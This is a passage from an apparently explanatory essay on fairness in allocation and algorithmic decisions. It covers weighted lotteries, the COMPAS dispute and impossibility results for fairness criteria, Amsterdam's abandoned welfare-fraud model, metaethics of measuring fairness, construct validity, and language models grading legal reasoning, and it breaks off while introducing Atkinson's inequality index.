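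In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) proposes a more definite rule, that a fairer outcome always takes priority over any fairness a lottery adds. Under this rule, the dying patient would get the medicine, but the colleague who did 51% of the work would always get the afternoon off.

Avoiding weighted lotteries also causes trouble when there are several items to distribute. Wintein and Heilmann think that Lazenby's view leads naturally to a method that gives everyone the whole-number part of their proportional share, then gives the leftover items to the people with the largest fractions. In their example, a landlord leaves six horses each to Alice and Bob and one to Charlie, but thieves take all but five. The proportional shares are 2.31, 2.31 and 0.38, so Alice and Bob get two horses each and Charlie gets the last one. When one stolen horse is returned, the shares rise to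 2.77, 2.77 and 0.46. Alice and Bob now have the largest fractions, so they get three horses each, and Charlie loses his because there are more horses to distribute. Wintein and Heilmann recommend borrowing methods for allocating seats in a parliament, some of which avoid this paradox.

### Whether anyone can calculate the weights

James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected that the chances in a weighted lottery are almost impossible to work out. A patient who will lose an arm has a stronger claim to medicine than one who will lose a finger, but there seems to be no accurate way to calculate how much stronger. They concluded that fairness does not require satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, because fairness cannot require the impossible.

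Sharadin points out that this objection, if it works, also applies to dividing money and food, because proportional shares depend on the strength of claims just as proportional chances do. He adds that only the ratio between the claims matters, and that the ratio is sometimes obvious, as when two patients will both die without the medicine. His main reply is that measuring claims is a background condition for following the theory, not part of the theory. He compares the theory to the rule that people should update their beliefs by the laws of probability. Hardly anyone knows exactly how confident they are in a belief, but this is a reason to use approximations, not to reject the rule.

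This is a good defence of Broome's theory, but it does not help anyone who has to run the lottery. If one patient might lose an arm and the other a finger, Piller would accept any chance from about 75% to 98% for the first patient. He suggests that one could pick a number from such a range at random. The second patient's chance could then be as high as about 25% or as low as 2%, and both figures would be equally defensible.

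### What a machine would need

A simple computer program could apply any of these rules without error if someone supplied the claims, their strengths and the rule. Changing any of these inputs can change what Ruth gets as much as a biased judge could. Under proportional division, she receives 33⅓. If the court decides that Miriam's 300 was an unenforceable gambling debt, Ruth's share doubles to 66⅔. If the court accepts all the debts but counts Ruth's claim as twice as strong because she is poor, she gets about 57. If it switches to equal losses, she gets nothing.

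People disagree about all three inputs, and better arithmetic would not settle those disagreements. A shared program would still have some value. If each court used its own rule, Ruth's award would depend on which court heard the case, much as an asylum applicant's chances depend on the judge. A legislature could prevent this by choosing one rule and having a machine apply it. Creditors would then at least know the rule before lending.

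The same disagreement may lie behind disputes over how to measure algorithms' fairness. Holm (2023) argues in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* that several mathematically incompatible tests for prediction systems all apply Broome's formula and differ only over what gives someone a claim. Castro and Loi (2023) object in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness* that Broome's principle concerns each individual's chance of getting a good, while these tests only compare ratios across groups. A group can have the right ratio even if some of its members never had a fair chance. In *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*, Castro still tries to show that Broome's theory can help choose between the tests. If it can, choosing a test requires first deciding what the people being judged are owed.

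## Fairness as a statistic about groups

Holm and Castro disagree about tests that compare groups. In these tests, a researcher counts how often a system flagged, refused or wrongly suspected the members of each group, and checks whether the figures match. Unlike Dwork and colleagues' condition, the tests don't require anyone to say how alike two individuals are. They also work on a secret algorithm or a courtroom, because the researcher only needs to know what the system decided and what happened afterwards.

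Much of this research grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It relies on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts that in 2016 the news website ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that its high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. Other researchers found that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

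Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these findings against the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Both sides had their facts right and disagreed because they used different criteria of fairness.

### Five criteria and the complaints they answer

Suppose a tool flags some defendants as high risk. Let Ŷ = 1 if the tool flags a person and Y = 1 if that person later reoffends, and let G be the person's group. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the tool flags.

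Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

This criterion addresses the complaint that a system singles out one group, or gives one group too few benefits such as jobs or university places. An employer can check it without knowing who would have done the job well, because the formula does not include the actual outcome, Y. For the same reason, a tool that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would fail the test if one group actually reoffended more. Chouldechova thinks the criterion suits hiring and admissions but is hard to justify for predicting crime.

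Equalised odds requires that people who will behave the same way have the same chance of a flag, whatever their group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

When y is 0, these are the false positive rates, the share of people who will not reoffend whom the tool flags. When y is 1, they are the true positive rates, the share of reoffenders whom it flags. The criterion addresses ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, that among people who did not reoffend, the tool misjudged some groups more often than others.

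Predictive parity requires a flag to be right equally often in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Each side of this equation is a positive predictive value. If the value is lower for one group, a flag is weaker evidence against that group's members, and a judge who trusts all flags equally will be too hard on them. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that it passed this test.

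Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every risk score S:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

If 30% of the men with a score of 30% reoffend but only 20% of the women with that score do, a judge who treats them alike overestimates the women's risk. Chouldechova cites early findings that an American tool for supervising people after conviction was calibrated by race but not by sex. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the people flagged in one group may, on average, score further above the cut-off than those flagged in the other.

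Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to the other group:

P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | X = x, G = a)

Here X is everything in the person's file, Ŷ(a) is the tool's actual decision and Ŷ(b) is the decision it would have made if the person had belonged to group b. The criterion addresses the complaint "you would have released me if I were white". According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Kusner and colleagues introduced it and based it on Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. To apply it, someone has to estimate how a different race would have changed the defendant's address, schooling and arrests. Changing the entry for race in the file is not enough, and COMPAS has no such entry. The estimate requires a causal model of society, and two plausible models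 can give different results for the same decision.

Some philosophers doubt that the comparison makes sense. The Stanford entry gives an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in which an algorithm with no data on applicants' sex learns that mathematics graduates make good programmers. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be male in our society, then nobody can change an applicant's sex and hold everything else fixed. Weinberger replies that a causal test can still work if it is applied to the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker responds to.

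Choosing between ProPublica's criterion and Northpointe's requires a view about what justifies detaining someone. The maxim of treating like cases alike does not help. Two defendants may be alike because they will behave the same way or because they have the same score, and the Stanford entry points out that the maxim supports either reading. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that could help, which is that a decision rule is unfair unless people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race. If only actual reoffending justifies detention, everyone who will not reoffend should face the same risk of being detained, which supports equalised odds. If the risk a judge can see at the time is enough to justify detention, a gap in error rates is less troubling.

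### Why the criteria conflict

A court might hope to avoid this choice by satisfying every criterion, but it usually can't. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. TPR is the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. In a group of N people:

1. pN people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them.
2. Correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
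3. (1 − p)N people do not reoffend. Dividing the wrong flags by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only p can differ on the right-hand side, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. For example, suppose that half the defendants from the north of a city reoffend and a fifth of those from the south do, and that PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in each group.

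| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally reliable in both places, but among people who would not reoffend, northerners are four times as likely as southerners to be flagged. The court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 120 southerners, but then only half of the flags in the south would be correct. Demographic parity would make flags in the south even less reliable. If the tool flagged 500 people in each group, at least 300 of the flags in the south would be wrong, because only 200 people there reoffend.

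In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica found a wider gap, partly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

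Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ between two groups, a tool with the same positive predictive value (PPV) in both cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The exception is slightly broader than the perfect prediction that writers usually mention. A tool that never flags anyone wrongly but misses half of the reoffenders in each group has a PPV of 1, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of one half in both.

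Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. A set of scores can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If its reoffenders have an average score of m₁ and everyone else has an average of m₀, then

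p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, so m₀ = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − m₁)

Both groups must have the same m₁ and m₀. If their base rates differ, the equation can hold for both only when m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

### How close a system can come

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come arbitrarily close to all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But in practice, few people insist on exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed gaps of a few percentage points and found large sets of possible models that roughly equalised false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, even when base rates differed moderately. They confirmed this in experiments on five real datasets.

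For example, if the base rates are 50% and 40%, the formula allows a tool to have a TPR of 80% in both groups, PPVs of 80% and 77%, and false positive rates of 20% and 16%. These gaps are all under five percentage points, and many people would accept them.

But a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference. Suppose the northern and southern base rates are still 50% and 20% and PPV is still 0.8, but the tool flags so few people that it catches only 20% of reoffenders. The false positive rates are then 5% and 1.25%. The gap is under four points, so the tool passes, even though an innocent northerner is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent southerner. Bell and colleagues found that fair models were often easier to find when an office had fewer places or loans to give out, and small rates like these may be part of the reason.

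In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) looked for fairness criteria that can hold together exactly. Among six common measures, they found seven pairs and five triples to which no further measure could be added. An office can therefore often satisfy two or three criteria at once, provided it can say which ones it cares about.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measured how much unfairness must remain. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, they proved that

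miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × [P(G = a | Y = 1) − P(G = a | Y = 0)]

Miscalibration is the difference between the two groups' reoffending rates among people with the same score. Imbalance is the difference between the two groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The formula gives more weight to scores and outcomes that are common in both groups. MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. The bracket is group a's share of reoffenders minus its share of non-reoffenders. In the example, northerners are 71% of reoffenders and 38% of non-reoffenders, so the bracket is about 0.33.

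Engineers can therefore reduce total unfairness by making the scores more accurate. An adjustment that makes the scores less accurate increases the total, and one that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves unfairness from one kind to another. This corrects the common belief that fairness always requires less accurate scores. However, the total can be misleading because unfairness towards one group cancels out unfairness towards the other, which doesn't help the people treated unfairly.

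### The same arithmetic for human judges

The formulas count decisions and outcomes, so they apply equally to a judge who decides without software. If her intuition were right about northerners and southerners as often as the tool in the example, her false positive rates would also be 20% and 5%. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point. If being unable to satisfy every criterion is a reason to reject a risk score, it is also a reason to reject the judge.

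Judges also make the trade-off differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret the gap between strict and lenient judges partly as a difference in which error they prefer, since a strict judge would rather jail someone harmless than release someone dangerous. The outcome then depends on the judge, as it does with the aims of sentencing. A court that used one score with one cut-off would make the same trade-off in every case. If the score were also more accurate than the judges, Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies that there would be less total unfairness to distribute.

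Courts seldom know their own error rates, and the evidence on the tools they use is also incomplete. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of eleven studies of pretrial tools. It found that the tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, although three studies reported worse predictions for defendants of colour. The review relied on predictive parity, the criterion that COMPAS met. The results might have been different for equalised odds, which researchers report less often.

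### Hedden's coins

The conflict between criteria is a problem for fairness only if fairness requires meeting them. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considered eleven statistical criteria and argued that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration. He described a perfectly fair prediction and checked which criteria it failed.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a weighted coin at random and then goes at random into one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. It does not use the room assignments, and no other method could predict better. In the simplest case, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

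| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm satisfies calibration and fails the other ten criteria, including demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. The impossibility results don't explain these failures, because the base rates are equal. The failures arise because Room B's coins have a chance of landing heads closer to 50%, which makes them harder to predict. Ignoring the labels and giving everyone a score of 50% would equalise the figures, but the scores would be useless.

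Hedden accepted that a gap in error rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that calibration may not be enough for fairness. He also distinguished the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of the decision based on it and of society at large. If a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, the best remedy may be to change the bail cut-off or the conditions that produced the different base rates, rather than the algorithm.

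Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that a coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas a defendant's risk score comes mainly from what other people with similar records did, because nobody can release the same defendant repeatedly to see how often he reoffends. They argue that judging people this way conflicts with a right to be treated as an individual, so fairness may require further conditions, such as equal error rates. Their argument shows that Hedden's example doesn't settle what fairness requires of COMPAS, but not that equalised odds is one of the requirements, because a right to individual treatment seems to count against using the score at all, even if its error rates are equal across groups.

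Other replies start from the difference between rooms and races, which Hedden acknowledged. Nobody's room affected which coin they got, whereas a person's race can affect where they live and how often the police stop them. The Stanford entry describes an argument by Grant that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower from a poor district has trouble proving it, because most of what the bank can see about her is also true of her neighbours. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Nobody could have made better predictions for room B in Hedden's example, but a bank could usually learn more about its poorer applicants by paying for the information.

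Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to the popular idea that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everybody, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that among people with a score of 30%, 30% of both men and women reoffend, but 50% of those under 25 do and only 20% of everyone older. The score is calibrated by sex, but it overstates the risk for a woman of sixty. Calibrating by age would leave other groups to check, and only perfect prediction would end the process, because one can always define a group of exactly the people the tool gets wrong. Hu's argument also applies to the other group statistics, so it is not a reason to return to equalised odds.

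A score can be calibrated and still be a poor basis for decisions. A bank could ignore income and score each applicant by their district's average default rate. If that average held for each racial group in the district, the score would be calibrated by race, but the bank would refuse every good borrower in a poor district. The statistician Sharad Goel, in the abstract of a talk in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, says that calibration provides little guarantee of equitable decisions, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In the example of the two halves of the city, equalizing error rates would wrongly flag 120 more southerners.

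Some recent papers try to reconcile the criteria or replace them. *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (Beigang 2023) proposes comparing only people from each group who match in every respect except the trait in question, such as race. Matching brings the base rates closer together, which weakens the conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity. But an auditor who matches Black and white defendants on arrests will miss any unfairness in how they came to be arrested. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that neither statistical nor causal criteria can explain why one algorithm seems morally worse than another when race influences the output of both. It tries to explain the difference by how the evidence came about, for example through housing policies that excluded minorities and so affected where crime occurs.

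Hedden seems right that an unequal false positive rate doesn't by itself show that a system is unfair, just as different grant rates don't show which of two asylum judges is wrong. But it does give the people who run the system something to explain, and "these cases were harder to predict" is a much better explanation when they have tried to improve those predictions.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

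Amsterdam tried to put one of these criteria into practice. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker flags suspicious applications for investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first check, aiming to investigate fewer people and find more errors. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later obtained the model and its results. Their account appears in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

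The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model used fifteen facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
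| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure, which is the reverse of predictive parity, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by all the others. The city chose the third measure, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the second because it thought that measure reflected the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

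The false positive share is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the last row of the table. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating, according to the city's labels. If the city had met its definition of fairness by bringing both shares to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

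Before using the model on live applications, the city tested it on past ones and had experts check the flags. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few governments do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

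To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant needed investigating and more weight to those in which a Western applicant did. For cases that had not needed investigating, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model learned between non-Western nationality and error. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city announced in the Dutch Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

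The correction also substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and it made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others. A more accurate model can reduce several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But reweighting alone adds no new information about applicants.

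The city then ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications between June and August 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than the city had planned, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them.

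Lighthouse Reports could explain only part of this. More than half of the training cases needed investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so the cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have been different in the summer of 2023, or the earlier equality between groups may have depended on details of the test data. In either case, a group statistic measures how a system treated one set of people, and the city had no guarantee that it would hold for the next set.

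The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another twelve months to improve the model. But the team could not confidently rule out that it discriminated, and Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

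Critics had opposed Smart Check for reasons that better figures would not have resolved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equality between migrants and others would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in certain postal codes. This is Hu's objection in practice. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone to find them was disproportionate. The council objected to how the city treated all applicants, so an equal false positive share would not have answered it.

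Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back was also a decision, and that it kept a biased process in place. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but has postponed it several times.

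## What a machine would be measuring

The Participation Council objected to scoring applicants at all, so no value of Amsterdam's chosen statistic would have satisfied it. A more ambitious device would be a fairness meter that takes the file on any official decision and scores the decision from 0 (completely unfair) to 100 (completely fair). If the meter gave the refusal of Alfie's disability allowance a 20, testing the meter would require some idea of what would make that score wrong.

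### Four accounts of the score

Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral claims are about. Its main theories differ on what a machine's fairness score would describe, and therefore on how that score could be wrong.

Realists think that the fairness of a decision is a fact independent of anyone's attitudes, much as the temperature of a room doesn't depend on who feels cold. On this view, if refusing Alfie was fair, a meter that scores the refusal as unfair is wrong, even if his mother, the department and every philosopher agree with the score. But it is hard to check whether the meter is right. Someone who builds a thermometer can test it in melting ice, which is at 0°C. The nearest equivalent for fairness is a case that hardly anyone doubts, such as punishing a man whom the court knows to be innocent. A meter that scored that as fair would be broken, but one that passed this test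 might still be useless for a ten-month-old who needs somewhat more care than other babies.

Relativists think that a decision is fair or unfair only by the standard of some community, so the meter is wrong if it misreports that standard. Researchers could test this by studying the community's laws, customs and opinions. A poll on Alfie's case would not be enough, because people can misapply their own standard. Voters who want the allowance to go to the children with the greatest needs might approve of the refusal only because they haven't read the hospital letters. Someone also has to choose the community, and British voters may not share a standard with the parents of disabled children. A more serious problem, especially for anyone who wants a machine to correct human prejudice, is that the meter could never score the community's own standard as unfair. In Hart's example of a law that bars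 people from parks because of their colour, a meter set to a community that supported the law would have to score it as fair.

Constructivists think fairness is whatever people would agree to under fair conditions. In Rawls's version, people choose principles for their society without knowing their place in it. They might choose a test for the allowance without knowing whether their child would be Alfie or a baby with no disability. The meter is wrong if they would have chosen a test that Alfie passes. But nobody has made such a choice, so the meter's builder has to predict it, and experts disagree. Rawls thought people in this position would give priority to the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would aim for the highest average welfare. The builder also has to decide which conditions are fair. Constructivists can reply that people agree more readily about fair conditions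 than about fair results, which is probably true, but the builder still has to choose.

Expressivists think that people who call a decision unfair are expressing disapproval of it, not describing it. If they are right, a machine could measure only how many people disapprove, and how strongly. It would be wrong if it reported 80% when the true figure was 50%. But someone can accept that 80% of people disapprove of the decision and still defend it, so the figure isn't a moral judgment. An expressivist can still say that a machine's verdict is wrong, which expresses disagreement with it. They can also criticise the machine for getting the facts wrong or contradicting itself.

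A builder would probably collect similar data under all four theories, recording what well-informed and impartial people think about many cases. A realist would treat those opinions as evidence of what is fair, while a relativist would treat them as a large part of what is being measured. This difference matters most when the machine disagrees with almost everyone. The realist has to consider that it may have detected an injustice people had missed, while the relativist would usually conclude that the machine was faulty.

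Existing tools avoid this problem by measuring whether decisions meet a standard somebody has already chosen. That is a more modest aim, and people can test it whichever theory is right. But they still have to check that the tool measures what its designers think it does.

### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence or social status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to algorithms and calls each of these unseen things a construct. To measure a construct, a researcher picks something observable that seems related to it and assumes a formula that connects the two.

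Even measuring a person's height involves assumptions. If h is the true height and eₙ is the error in the nth measurement, then

measurement n = h + eₙ

If the errors average zero, the average of many measurements will be close to the true height, h. But averaging doesn't remove errors that tend to be in the same direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites which found that men and women both overstate their height, and that men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would therefore exaggerate the height difference between men and women.

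A measurement is reliable if it gives about the same result each time, as long as what is being measured has not changed. Many American school districts rate teachers with formulas based on pupils' test scores. One formula gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept its designers want to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors are a problem of reliability and systematic errors are a problem of validity, which roughly matches the distinction between noise and bias. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects.

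| Aspect | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Clifford's two scores do not |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
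| Discriminant | Does it also pick up something else? | A patient's past medical costs partly reflect access to doctors |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that its designers did not use? | Measurements of height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already have good reason to believe? | People with low social status should tend to have worse health |
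| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores teach to the test |

Agreement with another measure is useful only if the other measure is sound. COMPAS scores would probably correlate well with scores from other tools that use arrests as a substitute for crimes, because they all share that fault.

Fairness is especially hard to measure because people disagree about what it is. According to Jacobs and Wallach, ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about values, although they seemed to be arguing about formulas. They think presenting a choice between values as mathematics hides it from the defendants it affects. The same number can also be a valid measure of one kind of fairness and an invalid measure of another. Amsterdam's false positive share, for instance, measured how evenly the city spread wrongful investigations but not whether it should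 score everyone.

AI developers do not usually make these checks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

### Models that grade legal reasoning

An experiment shows how graders can agree with one another without measuring the right thing. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to reason to a decision. Three senior law students and three other language models then graded its reasoning on 22 of the cases. For each of the four steps in the court's usual test, the graders compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with the court's and scored how comprehensive it was out of five.

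The models agreed with one another much more than the students did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 and the students 0.09. But the models' marks correlated only weakly with the students' average, with correlations ranging from 0.16 to 0.33 depending on the model. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were reliable but were not a valid substitute for human graders.

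The low agreement among the students makes that conclusion less certain. Raina and colleagues attribute it to the students giving nearly everything a four or a five, which leaves little room to agree by more than chance, and 87% of their marks were within one point of each other. But an unsteady yardstick also limits how well any grader can match it. If we take the 0.09 at face value, the highest correlation that a perfect grader could expect with the average of three students is roughly

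√[3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09)] ≈ 0.48

The best model's 0.33 is not so far below that. The experiment therefore shows that agreement between models is poor evidence of validity, but not that the models graded badly. The models were also unreliable when they marked how concise the reasoning was, with agreement of only 0.08.

The experiment also shows that judging a system by its correct decisions can be misleading. GPT-5.4 reached the same decision as the court in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on its instructions. But the court had found a violation in 77% of them, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done about as well. GPT-5.4's reasoning got only slightly higher marks when its decision was correct (4.27 on average) than when it was incorrect (4.20). In one case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners in Turkey, the court accepted that prison staff could not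 reasonably check large numbers of loose pages. GPT-5.4 missed this point and got two out of five for that step.

The graders took the court's own reasoning as their standard, so none of these marks measured fairness. A model that copied the court's mistakes would have scored well.

### Costs in place of needs

The best-known failure of validity in this field involved a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra help. This help was meant for the patients who needed the most care, but need is hard to observe, so the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Equally sick patients cost less if they have trouble getting to see a doctor. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting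 this would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

According to a follow-up, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor who compared only its accuracy across the two groups would have missed the mistake, which was choosing costs as the outcome to predict.

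A weakness of most group fairness criteria is that they take the recorded outcome as given. The makers of COMPAS define reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still overstate the chance that a Black defendant will commit a crime. Amsterdam likewise took its outcomes from its own past investigations.

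### Judging facts and judging violations

Labels can also be wrong because of the question the labelers were asked. Developers often ask people to label facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and then have a program apply a rule to those labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that this is not equivalent to asking people whether the comment breaks the rule.

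The researchers invented a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. For each one, they collected 2,000 pictures or comments. Twenty people answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a dog was large, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if any prohibited feature was present. Another twenty people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

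The factual questions produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 points for clothes and comments. The difference remained when the researchers told the people answering factual questions what the setting was, for example that the dogs would live in small indoor spaces. Models trained on the factual answers also wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on direct judgments, and they lost as much accuracy as if the researchers had thrown away at least half of the training data.

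Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a small mistake in a description, but the same mistake in a judgment could leave the owner without a home. On this view, the direct judgments are right and a model trained on facts is biased. A strict landlord might reply that the rule bans large dogs, and that people who see a large dog and allow it are the biased ones. The two sides disagree about what the rule is for, which the experiment cannot settle.

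The experiment used invented rules and online workers, so the effect may be much larger or smaller among trained officials. Still, Australia's care tool also separates recording the facts from applying the rule, so its funding levels might well differ from those the assessors would choose directly. The experiment gives little indication of whether they would be higher or lower.

### An index that displays its value judgment

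A measure that depends on a value judgment can at least make it visible. The British economist Tony Atkinson designed a measure of income inequality with this aim in 1970. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, explains how it works. The index imagines an independent judge who is comparing distributions of income, and asks what income, if everybody had it, the judge would consider exactly as good as the actual distribution. If m is the average income and e is this equivalent income, the index is

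A = 1 − e/m

For n people with incomes y₁ to yₙ,

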